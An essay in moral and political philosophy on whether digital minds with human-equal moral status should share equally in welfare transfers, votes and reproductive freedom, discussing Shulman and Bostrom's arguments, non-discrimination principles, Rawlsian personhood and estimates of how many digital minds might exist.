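# Unequal treatment of digital minds with equal moral status: non-discrimination, political equality and reproductive liberty

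## Digital minds and the conflict between equality and human interests

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whether copied from a human brain or built from scratch. No one knows whether any exist yet. If some come to exist and matter morally as much as people do, ordinary ideas of fairness seem to require that states give them the same welfare entitlements, voting rights and freedom to have offspring that people have. But anyone with the hardware can copy software quickly, and a digital mind might need very few resources. A digital population could outgrow the human one within years, and under equal rules it could draw most of the public budget and cast most of the votes. Rules that favour humans would prevent this, but they look much like discrimination.

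Shulman and Bostrom (2020) posed the problem in this form in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, an essay from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The published version, Shulman and Bostrom (2021), is a chapter of the Oxford collection *Rethinking Moral Status*.

### The terms

A program would be a digital mind if it remembered its week, really wanted to finish a project and really disliked being interrupted. A whole-brain emulation is a digital mind that reproduces the functional organisation of a particular human brain. For example, if engineers scanned Anna's brain in fine detail and ran a working model of it on a computer, the resulting mind would remember her schooldays and dislike the food she dislikes.

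A copy is a digital mind made by duplicating another. It starts out identical to the original and then diverges. If engineers duplicate Anna's emulation at noon, then have one do tax returns while the other calls an old friend, by evening the two share every memory from before noon and none from after. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact or nearly exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, which matters a great deal when someone has to count people. After an afternoon of different experiences, it seems natural to count two people.

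A being has moral status if it or its interests matter morally for its own sake. A dog has moral status, so kicking it wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a car wrongs at most the car's owner. Two beings have equal moral status when the same interest counts equally in each and neither ranks below the other in basic protections. If Anna and her emulation each face a month of the same pain, and a doctor can spare only one of them, the fact that the emulation runs on silicon is no reason to choose Anna. Beings with equal status can still warrant different treatment because their interests can differ. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later list of tentative theses, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) give the example of two patients with equal status, where a life-saving treatment perhaps ought to go to the younger one, who will gain more from it.

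### How likely digital minds are, and how many there might be

The problem assumes that some digital minds have the same moral status as humans and asks what would follow. It does not require showing that any present AI system is conscious. One could still dismiss the question if digital minds were very improbable or certain to stay rare. Two recent attempts to quantify this give little support for doing so, though both are less reliable than their figures make them look.

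Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen were researchers on digital minds, 18 worked in AI research and policy, 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academic specialists, seven were professional forecasters, and four claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined a digital mind more narrowly than above, as a computer system capable of subjective experience whose welfare capacity (roughly, how far things can go well or badly for it) is at least about that of a typical human. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will ever create one. The median chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

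The answers on growth bear most directly on the conflict. Caviola and Saad asked how long after the first digital mind it would take for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of a given number of humans. The median answers were two years for a million humans, five years for a billion and ten for a trillion. Respondents pointed out that whoever can afford to train one system probably has enough computing power to run many, and that duplication is cheap. However, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and would arrive by 2040. They also disagreed widely. Excluding those who answered "never", the mean time to match a billion humans was about 89 years, because a few people expected very slow growth.

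Most respondents to the survey reported some connection to communities that already take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism and AI safety, and Caviola and Saad warn that such people may be overrepresented. The digital-minds researchers gave a median probability of 50.5% for a digital mind by 2040, while the professional forecasters gave 15%. Seven forecasters are too few to be reliable, but one would expect a gap in this direction if people interested in digital minds are also more confident that they will be created. However, Caviola and Saad also cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which 582 AI researchers gave median probabilities of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100 for AI systems with subjective experience. Those figures are close to Caviola and Saad's, although the larger survey did not ask about human-level welfare capacity or explicitly include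 brain simulations.

Total welfare capacity also doesn't tell us how many digital minds there are. A total equal to that of a billion humans could belong to a billion minds or to far fewer minds with more capacity each, and the survey deliberately set no rule for telling one digital mind from two. Welfare economists might manage without such a rule, but officials could not compile an electoral register without one.

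In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tries to count individual digital minds and has to loosen the definition to do so. Shiller counts AI systems that show enough of five observable traits, whether or not they are conscious: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence.

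Shiller's first method estimates the number of digital minds from demand. For each possible use (virtual friends, teachers, household robots, office workers, inhabitants of simulated worlds), it estimates when a viable product might appear and how many customers would adopt it, then adds up the results. The median totals are 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The upper figure for 2050 is about 91 billion, but this assumes that every use reaches the top of its range.

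The second method works from the supply of computing power:

number of minds = (total computing power × share that goes to digital minds) ÷ computing power per mind

In Shiller's moderate scenario, the world's AI chips in 2050 can perform about 3.25 × 10²⁵ operations per second. If 0.01% of that capacity goes to digital minds, it could run about 2.3 billion minds at once if each needs as much as a small language model of 2023 (1.4 × 10¹² operations per second), or about 3.3 million if each needs as much as a common estimate for the human brain (10¹⁵). How much computing power a mind needs is contestable, and the choice between these two benchmarks changes the result by a factor of roughly 700. The 0.01% share is also a guess. Shiller calls the whole analysis highly preliminary, and the two methods agree on a number in the low billions only if the smaller benchmark is used.

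Many of the 1.34 billion systems would be companions that run for a few hours a week, and Shiller does not claim that they would have equal moral status, so the figure is not a forecast of future claimants or voters. Even if they all had equal status, they would be far fewer than the roughly eight billion humans alive now. But the demand model assumes that companies build digital minds to serve customers, which leaves out the mechanism that makes the conflict severe, digital minds reproducing on their own. Shiller notes that "free agents", AI systems that pursue their own aims without an assigned role, might reproduce if no regulation stopped them, and that this could lead to very large numbers. The median case therefore yields a large new minority, and digital minds would become an overwhelming majority only in one of the high scenarios or if they reproduced on their own.

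### What Shulman and Bostrom argue

Shulman and Bostrom begin by listing nine ways in which digital minds might get more well-being out of a given resource than humans can, including cheap reproduction, a low cost of living and faster thought. They call a being that does this to a superhuman degree a super-beneficiary. They then separate the question of whether anyone should create such beings from that of how to respond if they already exist. The conflict over equality arises mainly in the second question.

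According to Shulman and Bostrom, a simple utilitarian, who counts only total welfare, would have to give all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. They accept that many moral views deny this duty. On a deontological view, which forbids, requires or permits some acts whatever total good they produce, giving away one's own possessions is often supererogatory (good but not required), and redistributing other people's may be wrong. But they argue that rejecting the utilitarian conclusion does not solve the problem, because three widely held principles may be enough by themselves to force hard choices: public transfers should not discriminate, members of a political community should have equal power over its decisions (political equality), and everyone should be free to decide whether and how often to have offspring (reproductive liberty).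 A basic income open to a fast-multiplying population would soon exhaust the state's ability to pay, and democratic rules would give that population control over taxes, transfers and property law.

The second half of that argument assumes much less about digital minds than the first. Minds much like ours, with no extraordinary capacity for bliss, would create the same pressure if there were enough of them and they had the entitlements of citizens. The problem therefore remains even if super-beneficiaries are far-fetched.

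### Four claims in conflict

Shulman and Bostrom do not lay the problem out as a set of incompatible claims, but their discussion lends itself to it. In this reconstruction, the trouble comes from wanting to keep all four of the following:

1. Some digital minds, including ones that are easy to copy, have equal moral status with humans.
2. Equal moral status brings an equal claim on public transfers and an equal vote.
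3. Equal moral status brings equal freedom to reproduce.
4. Humans keep a liveable income and a real say in collective decisions.

Let there be H humans, D digital minds and a transfer budget B. Under claim 2, each individual receives B/(H + D), and humans hold H/(H + D) of the votes. Under claim 3, nobody may cap D. Copies have the same moral status as the minds they came from if, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, how a being came into existence doesn't affect its status. D can therefore keep growing, and both fractions shrink as it does. When there are nine digital minds for each human, humans hold a tenth of the votes, and each human receives a tenth of what they would if only humans shared the same budget.

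The four claims conflict only under further assumptions. Besides fast and cheap copying, the conflict over income requires that B fail to keep pace with D. The stipend might hold up if every new digital mind earned well and paid tax. Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to doubt this. If digital minds are produced until their wages only just cover their costs, competition could push pay down towards a machine's subsistence level. That may be too little to keep a human alive, and minds earning so little could pay little tax. The conflict over votes requires that the digital majority sometimes want something that humans do not. If that majority reliably voted to protect human incomes, half of claim 4 would still hold, but it is less clear whether humans would have a real say in government or would merely be treated well by those who rule them.

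Each claim has people who would reject it. Those who think machines cannot have equal moral status reject claim 1, but we are supposing here that digital minds have it. Claim 1 would also never come true if no one created such minds. Shulman and Bostrom cite Nicholas Agar's book *Humanity's End* (2010) for a similar argument that humans have reason, at least from their own standpoint, to oppose the creation of "posthumans" with greater status, power or potential for well-being. This reply no longer helps once the minds exist.

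Claim 2 has the most varied opponents. Some contractarians, who derive justice from the terms that parties would agree to, may hold that if humans had much more power than digital minds, they would be entitled to a correspondingly larger share. Others appeal to agent-relative reasons, which depend on who is acting, such as a parent's reason to help their own child first. They extend these reasons to a species, and Shulman and Bostrom point to Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice" as an example. But the claim is hard to give up. According to *Artificial Persons* (2026), John Rawls derives the freedom and equality of citizens from two moral powers they share, usually given as the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. An emulation of a citizen would presumably have both. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a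 digital mind with a cognitive makeup like an ordinary adult's. She is bound by the same rules as everyone else in her society, but she may not vote, own property or sign contracts. Bradley and Saad count this among the wrongs done to her and call it wrongful disenfranchisement.

Shulman and Bostrom themselves would loosen claim 3 and the voting half of claim 2. In their later *Propositions*, they hold that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They also hold that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run. They argue that humans with the same power to multiply would face similar limits, so the limits would depend on that power rather than on a mind's hardware.

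The remaining option is to give up claim 4. A simple utilitarian would do so without much regret, and an egalitarian who found every restriction on votes or copying intolerable would do so less willingly. The deontologist's denial of a duty to give everything away is compatible with all four claims, so it does not resolve the conflict among them. A stricter deontologist might reject public transfers as a wrongful taking of what belongs to others, and so drop part of claim 2. Humans who own land or shares would then keep their incomes whatever the size of the digital population, at least until a digital majority voted to change property law. But humans who had lived on wages would have nothing if those wages had fallen to what it costs to run a machine.

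## What non-discrimination requires between beings of equal status

Much of the conflict depends on the inference from equal moral status to equal payments, equal votes and equal freedom to have offspring. The principles that philosophers usually cite against discrimination between humans and digital minds do not establish that inference, because they cover a narrow class of cases and concern a being's status rather than what anyone should do for it.

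### The two principles and their limits

Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, a short list that he revised in 2005, declared substrate (the material a mind runs on) morally irrelevant as long as it makes no difference to functionality or consciousness. He called "carbon-chauvinism" objectionable on the same grounds as racism, and added that deliberate design does not change a being's moral status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 chapter, gave both ideas the wording that later work uses. Take any two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

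- Substrate non-discrimination: if the only difference between them is what they run on, their moral status is the same.
- Ontogeny non-discrimination: if the only difference between them is how they came into existence, their moral status is the same.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend substrate non-discrimination by comparison with racism. They hold that substrate lacks fundamental moral significance for the same reason that skin colour does. They defend ontogeny non-discrimination with human cases. In vitro fertilisation involves deliberate choice in making a person, and they see no reason to think that this affects the child's status. Even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other baby. Neither principle implies that a computer could be conscious, so a sceptic about machine consciousness can accept both.

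Read strictly, neither principle covers Anna and her emulation, because they differ in both substrate and origin. But suppose engineers used the scan of Anna's brain to grow a biological duplicate of her. The duplicate would differ from Anna only in origin and from the emulation only in substrate, so the two principles together imply that all three would have the same status.

The condition about functionality and experience greatly restricts the principles. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of a procedure during pregnancy that causes a child to develop without a brain. That child's status differs from other children's because it has no mind, and a child with the same condition from natural causes would have the same status. Shulman and Bostrom likewise urge care with digital minds that are not exact duplicates of some human mind, since some of them would differ from one another more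 than a human mind differs from a cat's. Even Anna's emulation stops having exactly Anna's experiences within moments. It seems reasonable to read "the same conscious experience" as the same kind and range of experience, but that still leaves out a digital mind built from scratch that reflects and plans as well as we do but works quite differently. The principles don't apply to such a mind, so they don't imply that it ranks below us.

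Bostrom and Shulman note two theories of moral status on which substrate non-discrimination might fail even for duplicates. Mary Ann Warren holds that certain psychological capacities are enough for moral status, but that a being with lesser capacities can also gain status through its relationships with beings of higher status, as babies and pets do. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that produced the human could easily have produced someone with typical human faculties. Two beings with the same simple mind could therefore differ in status if only one had a human family, on Warren's theory, or if only one could easily have had typical human faculties, on Kagan's.

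Neither theory would lower the status of Anna's emulation, who has all of Anna's capacities, so her status doesn't need to depend on her relatives or on what she might have been. The theories matter more for simpler digital minds, whose status they could raise. Kagan also gives weight to what a being has the potential to become, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the potential to grow into a supermind could raise a being's status even more than a baby's potential raises the baby's.

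### Equal consideration and identical treatment

Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests requires us to give the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. Singer stresses that this can lead to different treatment and different rights, since a right to vote would be of no use to a dog. Ronald Dworkin distinguishes equal treatment, which means getting the same share of some good or burden, from treatment as an equal, which means getting the same concern and respect as anyone else. He imagines a parent with one dose of medicine and two sick children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable. Flipping a coin to decide who gets the medicine would give the children equal chances but would not show equal concern for them.

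Where digital minds are involved, identical treatment could have very unequal effects. Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider an emulation that has committed a crime and faces four years in prison. If it runs a thousand times faster than a brain, four calendar years would feel like 4,000 years, while four years of its own experience would pass in about a day and a half. They state, but do not argue for, a principle that subjective duration is what counts.

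Equal consideration is a weak guarantee on its own. A ruler could weigh everyone's interests impartially and still conclude that some people should serve the others. *Artificial Persons* notes that Rawls rejected mere "equality of consideration" because slave and caste systems could satisfy it. Dworkin also thought that some goods, such as the vote, call for strictly equal treatment. The claim that equal status does not mean identical treatment is therefore much more convincing for medicine or cash benefits than for votes, because much of the point of a vote is having the same share as everyone else.

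### Grounds for treating equals differently

Bostrom and Shulman list several grounds on which two beings of equal status may warrant different treatment. An emulation whose personality and memories are indistinguishable from Anna's is a good test of these grounds, because the two have no psychological difference that could justify treating them differently.

Differences in interests are a good reason to treat beings of equal status differently, but they won't necessarily favour the human. Suppose a fire breaks out in a building that contains both Anna and the only computer running her emulation, and a firefighter can save just one of them. If a backup of the emulation from last night exists elsewhere, the firefighter should save Anna, because she would lose her life and the emulation would lose only a day. (This assumes that waking up from a backup counts as surviving, which is contestable.)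 Without a backup, the argument may well favour the emulation instead, because good hardware could keep the emulation running for centuries, in which case the emulation has more life to lose than Anna.

Special ties are another ground for unequal treatment. On many moral theories, a parent has two reasons not to harm their own child: the child's moral status and the relationship between them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky add that the relationship would still matter if there were another child exactly like the parent's own. Anna's husband may therefore have a reason to rescue Anna that he lacks in the emulation's case, although he might feel less sure of this if the emulation also remembers their wedding. A benefits clerk who has never met Anna or her emulation does not share his reason, and it is disputed whether people have a tie of this kind to their whole species. Creators may also have special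 duties to the minds they create, so the laboratory that scanned Anna might owe her emulation more than it owes her.

Promises work in much the same way. If an employer promised Anna a pension before the scan, equal status does not entitle the emulation to a second one, any more than it entitles Anna's neighbour to one. The emulation has a better case than the neighbour, though, because she remembers working for thirty years and being promised a pension. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of an AI might collectively hold some rights and responsibilities, such as intellectual property or a reputation, much as a person today answers for what they did years ago. If so, the two women might share the pension. The right answer would be the same if the second Anna were a biological duplicate, so the promise gives no reason to favour humans as such.

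The practical ground is more troubling. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of copies that come from illegal mass replication, to discourage people from making them. This does not violate ontogeny non-discrimination as they word it, because it does not change the copies' moral status. But it disadvantages beings for the way someone else brought them into existence, as older laws did to children whose parents were not married. This objection is weaker if the offender copied herself. Each copy then remembers deciding to break the law, and if people remain responsible for what their earlier selves did, each copy arguably shares the blame. The objection applies fully to copies of an emulation whom a thief duplicated against her will. There is no reason to apply such a measure to Anna's emulation, who came from a single lawful scan.

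Bostrom and Shulman also allow that non-discrimination principles may need "circumscription" so that the social framework is politically feasible and broadly acceptable. This is risky because it could let other people's prejudice justify unequal treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* entry describes a restaurant owner who won't hire people of a certain race because he would lose the business of racist customers. His refusal seems discriminatory even though race does affect his profits. If equal rules for emulations were infeasible only because human voters disliked emulations, limiting those rules would have the same fault. Feasibility is a better reason for unequal treatment when the alternative is bankruptcy or civil war.

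Differences in capacities, especially in how easily a mind can be copied, matter most for the conflict over equality. Bostrom and Shulman compare special rules on reproduction for digital minds with campaign finance laws, which restrict the political speech of billionaires and corporations because of how much they can spend on it. Anna's emulation thinks and feels as Anna does, but the emulation could have an adult duplicate the same day. Whether the emulation is still a functional duplicate of Anna depends on what "functionality" includes. If it includes how easily a mind can be copied, then no emulation has the same functionality as a human, and substrate non-discrimination doesn't guarantee any emulation equal status with us. It makes more sense to take "functionality" to mean how the mind works. The emulation then has the same moral status as Anna, and the ease of copying affects only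 which rules should apply to the emulation.

### Would we accept the same rule for humans?

A restriction on digital minds with a given capacity may be acceptable if it would be acceptable for humans with the same capacity. Shulman and Bostrom apply this general test to reproduction when they claim that humans with the same power to multiply as digital minds would face similar limits.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why a test like this is appropriate. Many everyday norms are what they call mid-level principles, which suit us because of facts about human life, such as that pregnancy takes nine months and a child takes fifteen to twenty years to mature. People easily mistake these norms for fundamental moral truths. When the facts change, the norm may have to change for anyone the new facts apply to, whether digital or biological.

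A law that barred emulations from testifying in court would fail this test, since nobody would accept such a ban on humans just because they had learned to copy themselves. A law that capped copying by digital minds but exempted any human who gained the same ability would also fail.

The test is also easy to misuse, because "humans with that capacity" could mean all humans or only a few. If everyone can copy themselves, legislators who restrict copying also restrict themselves. If only a small minority can, the majority might accept a very harsh restriction that would never affect it. The second situation is closer to the one digital minds would face early on, while humans still make the laws. Anyone who uses the test should therefore imagine being among those the rule restricts.

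The same restriction can also burden some minds more than others. Anna's emulation would presumably mind a limit on reproduction about as much as Anna would in the same position. A digital mind whose designers gave it an overwhelming desire for descendants might mind far more. Someone who imagined a human with its copying ability but ordinary human desires would overlook this difference.

### When a neutral rule discriminates

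Suppose a legislature passes a law under which no person may create more than ten new persons a year. The law doesn't mention digital minds, but it would leave virtually every human unaffected, and virtually everyone it restricted would be digital.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generically defines discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Philosophers disagree about what "because of" means here. A motivational view requires the trait to be among someone's reasons for imposing the disadvantage, while an explanatory view requires only that the trait causally explain it. Direct discrimination fits either view. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule does more harm to people with the trait, even if nobody considered the trait. The standard example is an employer who hires only applicants with a high school diploma where Black people are less likely than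 white people to have finished school.

The difference matters when drafting a law on copying. A law that bars "digital minds" from reproducing freely, on the ground that digital minds tend to multiply, discriminates directly even if the legislature cares only about population growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, describes a parallel case in which an employer fires a woman because he expects women of her age to take time off after having children. His main aim is to keep the workplace fully staffed, but he has still committed sex discrimination. Similarly, a law against digital minds reproducing freely would take a freedom from an emulation whose hardware makes copying impossible because of what other digital minds can do, whereas the ten-person limit would never affect her.

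It is harder to decide whether the ten-person limit burdens digital minds because they are digital. Under one common test, the "but for" test, a trait causes a disadvantage if the person would have escaped the disadvantage without the trait. If Anna's emulation had a biological body but could still duplicate herself in an afternoon, the limit would still restrict her, so her substrate would not be the cause. If she had a biological body and only ordinary human fertility, the limit would make no difference to her, and her substrate would seem to be the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Hu, who argues that we cannot run the test without first choosing which related facts to hold fixed, and that this choice can presuppose the answer.

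Shulman and Bostrom's test settles the comparison in advance by holding the capacity fixed. A rule passes only if it would also be acceptable for humans with the same capacity. The test would permit too much if it required only that the rule apply equally to them. For example, a rule that allowed employers to fire anyone who became pregnant would treat a pregnant man as badly as a pregnant woman, but it would still be unfair to women. That rule fails the test because hardly anyone would accept it if anyone could become pregnant. A limit on copying, however, could well be acceptable even if everyone could copy themselves.

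Philosophers offer several accounts of when an unequal effect is wrong. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, argues that neutral policies sometimes wrong people by making an earlier injustice worse. She starts from a 1969 American case, *Local 189, United Papermakers v. United States*, in which a court struck down a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. On this account, a limit on copying would not wrong the first digital minds if they had suffered no earlier injustice for it to compound. But if companies had owned digital minds and used their labour for years without paying them, a later rule that tied state benefits to past earnings would compound that injustice and so could wrong them, however neutral its wording.

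According to Moreau, in *Discrimination and Subordination*, a policy can also subordinate people by accommodating a more privileged group's needs at their expense. Polling stations that accept only fingerprints as identification would suit humans and shut out every emulation that has no body. This seems wrong even if nobody has mistreated an emulation before. The limit on copying is less clear. It protects human interests at some cost to digital minds, but if digital minds are richer, faster and more numerous than humans, it's doubtful that humans are the privileged group.

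In Moreau's theory, as Hellman (2020) summarises it, discrimination can wrong people in three ways: by subordinating them, by infringing freedoms to which they are entitled, or by denying them access to basic goods. Each is a way of failing to treat a person as an equal. If having offspring is a basic good, a limit that leaves every digital mind free to have some is much easier to defend than a total ban.

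In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen gives three reasons not to infer injustice from unequal effects alone. First, a disadvantage in one respect need not be unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. A digital mind with less freedom to copy itself may also have a very long life and low living costs, so its total share could still be fair. Second, distributive justice is concerned with individuals, and group averages hide how individuals fare. The ten-person limit would be no burden to an emulation who wants no copies but a heavy one to an emulation who wants a thousand. Third, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that indirect discrimination would be unjust as such only if strict egalitarianism were correct, and strict egalitarianism seems vulnerable to the levelling-down objection that it favours making some people worse off even when nobody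 gains. For example, a state could remove the inequality in our case by forbidding humans to have children too.

These arguments make it implausible that a limit on copying is unjust merely because it affects only digital minds, but they don't show that any particular limit is just. The case for a limit is strongest when uncontrolled copying would also ruin existing digital minds, for instance by using up a basic income they depend on, and when no milder limit would prevent this. A limit that serves only to preserve human dominance would be hard to defend on any of these accounts except perhaps Hellman's, and then only if the digital minds had suffered no earlier injustice.

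### Equality among different kinds of person

The two non-discrimination principles apply only to duplicates, so equality with most other digital minds needs a different basis. *Artificial Persons*, by the philosophers Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar, bases it on the two moral powers that Rawls attributes to citizens. Rawls holds in *Political Liberalism* that anyone with both powers is a full and equal member of society in questions of justice. The first, the capacity for a sense of justice, is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The second, the capacity for a conception of the good, is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could have both powers without being sentient, meaning without any feelings or experiences, but they do not think any current system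 has them.

Rawls treats these powers as range properties. Being inside a circle is a range property, because a point near the edge is just as much inside as a point at the centre. Similarly, someone with an unusually good sense of justice may make a better judge, but everyone who meets the minimum has the same basic claims as a citizen. On this view, a digital mind with an unfamiliar design can be our equal, and one with far greater moral insight than ours would not have a higher status as a citizen.

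Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four possible responses to artificial persons:

- *Revise*: add a sentience requirement to Rawls's conception of the person.
- *Reject*: replace his conception with one that rests on a more contested theory of what persons are.
- *Extend*: count artificial persons as persons on the same terms as humans.
- *Rethink*: count them as persons, but work out afresh what different kinds of person owe one another.

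They argue against *Revise* by imagining an artificial system that has both moral powers but no feelings. An upgrade then gives it the faint sentience of a shrimp and changes nothing else. It seems absurd that this would turn it from something with the standing of a chair into a full citizen. Requiring more sentience would only move the arbitrary line, and making standing depend on the degree of sentience would create a caste system, in which a human with a blunted capacity for pleasure might rank below other humans. They argue that *Reject*, which Lazar once briefly defended, gives up on finding terms that people with deeply different beliefs can all accept. Someone who thinks only sentient beings have moral status will not find all of this convincing. But none of it threatens the standing of Anna's emulation, if she has Anna's experiences as well as her moral powers.

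Given equal status, the choice that matters is between *Extend* and *Rethink*. *Extend* leads fairly directly to equal payments, votes and reproductive freedom. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject it because existing principles of justice presuppose a human form of life. Rawls thought justice arises among people who are vulnerable to attack, live with moderate scarcity and are similar enough in power that nobody can dominate the rest. But artificial persons might split into many copies, merge again, restore themselves from a saved state and survive indefinitely. Rawls also asks us to choose principles as if we did not know which position in society we would occupy, which requires us to consider how things look from each one. Humans may be unable to do this for a person with no inner life.

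Howells-Whitaker and Lazar conclude that artificial persons would have claims as genuine as ours but with different content. To work out that content, they would start from more basic convictions about fairness, freedom and equality and ask what these imply for a population of humans and artificial persons. They do not settle on particular institutions, but they raise the possibility that the two groups would live under separate constitutions, somewhat like separate peoples under international law.

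Their argument gives good reason to doubt that identical rules are always fair, but little help in deciding how rules should differ. Separate principles for separate kinds of person could easily be used to disguise segregation. Rawls's criterion of reciprocity is a better safeguard. Anyone who proposes terms of cooperation must think it reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not because they are dominated or manipulated. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use this criterion to argue against denying artificial persons a share of what they help to produce. It would also correct the main weakness of Shulman and Bostrom's test, which is that only humans' acceptance might end up counting. Anna's emulation could reasonably accept a limit on copying that keeps a basic income affordable for everyone, including her, but it is much harder to see why she would accept having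 no vote.

A more radical objection is that the whole vocabulary is wrong. On this view, Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions* takes ideas such as rights, consent and an oppressed caste from evolved creatures, who resent servitude, and applies them to minds whose wants depend on how they were trained. If an AI system were trained only to produce political propaganda, for example, keeping it off social media might hurt it far more than censorship hurts a person, and treating this as a question of free speech would miss what is at stake for it. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that we may owe compensation to AI systems that are successfully aligned, meaning that they have the goals their makers intended. But if such a system wants only what its makers want, it's unclear what use it would have for compensation.

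Nobody knows which kinds of digital mind will exist, so it makes sense for the *Propositions* to work out principles for a wide range of cases, even if some never apply. Analogies with humans may well be unreliable here, but arguments from first principles could be at least as unreliable, and using both gives some chance of catching the errors of each. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't show that any particular analogy is sound. The analogies are least reliable for minds that engineers design from scratch with unfamiliar desires. Anna's emulation had a human upbringing and wants a vote, an income and perhaps a family for the same reasons as Anna, so familiar ideas about rights fit her well until she starts to copy herself.

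## Whether resources must go to whoever gains the most welfare

Equal status means that a digital mind's interests count as much as Anna's, but it doesn't determine how to divide scarce resources between them. One simple rule would give each unit of resource to whoever gains the most welfare from it. A digital mind might gain more than Anna from every unit, which would leave her with nothing. Most moral theories reject this rule, but some of those still leave humans very little, and many leave each human less as digital minds multiply.

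### Utility monsters, super-beneficiaries and super-patients

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a "utility monster", a being that always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. If the right act is whatever produces the most total welfare, everyone ought to sacrifice themselves to the monster. Nozick thought this unacceptable and counted it against utilitarianism.

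Derek Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine a utility monster, a being that gains far more welfare from resources than anyone else. Billions of starving people would gain a great deal from a small part of the monster's resources, so leaving everything to the monster would maximise total welfare only if its life were millions of times as good as any life we know. But Parfit added that an enormous population, which is easy to imagine, could play the same role as the monster. Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, rejects the assumption that a utility monster must be very well off. To maximise total welfare, one only needs to know how much the next unit of resources would add to each person's welfare. A miserable being that gained a lot from each unit would receive nearly everything and might still be worse off than everyone else.

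Shulman and Bostrom think the term "utility monster" could be offensive and prefer "super-beneficiary". They distinguish super-beneficiaries from super-patients, beings with a higher moral status than a human. Suppose some amount of electricity gives Anna one hour of pleasure and a digital mind a thousand equally pleasant hours. If each hour counts equally, the digital mind is a super-beneficiary with the same moral status as Anna. If an hour of its pleasure counted for more than an equally pleasant hour of hers, it would be a super-patient.

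Philosophers disagree about whether super-patients are possible. Some think that humans have a full moral status that nothing can exceed, while Kagan thinks that status depends on psychological capacities, which some beings could have to a superhuman degree. We assume equal status, so only super-beneficiaries are relevant here.

### Nine routes to more welfare per unit of resource

Four of Shulman and Bostrom's nine routes work on almost any theory of well-being:

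- *Reproductive capacity.* A population of digital minds can grow until hardware or energy runs out.
- *Cost of living.* Digital minds don't need food, housing or medicine. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of an energy budget that could sustain one human for a month or ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.
- *Subjective speed.* Computer hardware cycles millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years in one calendar year. Running twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware at first, so each subjective year doesn't become cheaper. The advantage is that a rich digital mind can go on buying more life at about the same price, which a rich human can't do.
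- *Mind scale.* If welfare grows more slowly than cost as minds get bigger, many tiny minds would produce the most welfare. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

The other five depend on what well-being is. According to hedonism, it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Engineers could remove the boredom and tolerance that make human pleasures fade (hedonic skew), and perhaps create pleasures more intense than any human can feel (hedonic range). Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think that our pleasures are weaker than they could be. An animal can lose all its future offspring by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal adds nearly as many. Selection pressure for extreme pain would therefore have been stronger than for extreme pleasure.

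If well-being consists of getting what one wants, engineers could create minds whose preferences take few resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would exclude this wish as unreasonable, but a digital mind could also want love and knowledge and get them in virtual reality with few resources. It is more doubtful that digital minds could gain more welfare by having stronger preferences. Someone's choices can show which of their own desires is stronger, but choices alone don't show whether one person's desire is stronger than another's.

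Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for us whatever our attitude to them. A digital mind could have far more knowledge and deeper friendships than we can, and it might never lose motivation halfway through a project. Shulman and Bostrom also include flourishing under these theories, since a digital mind could exercise its characteristic capacities at least as fully as a human does.

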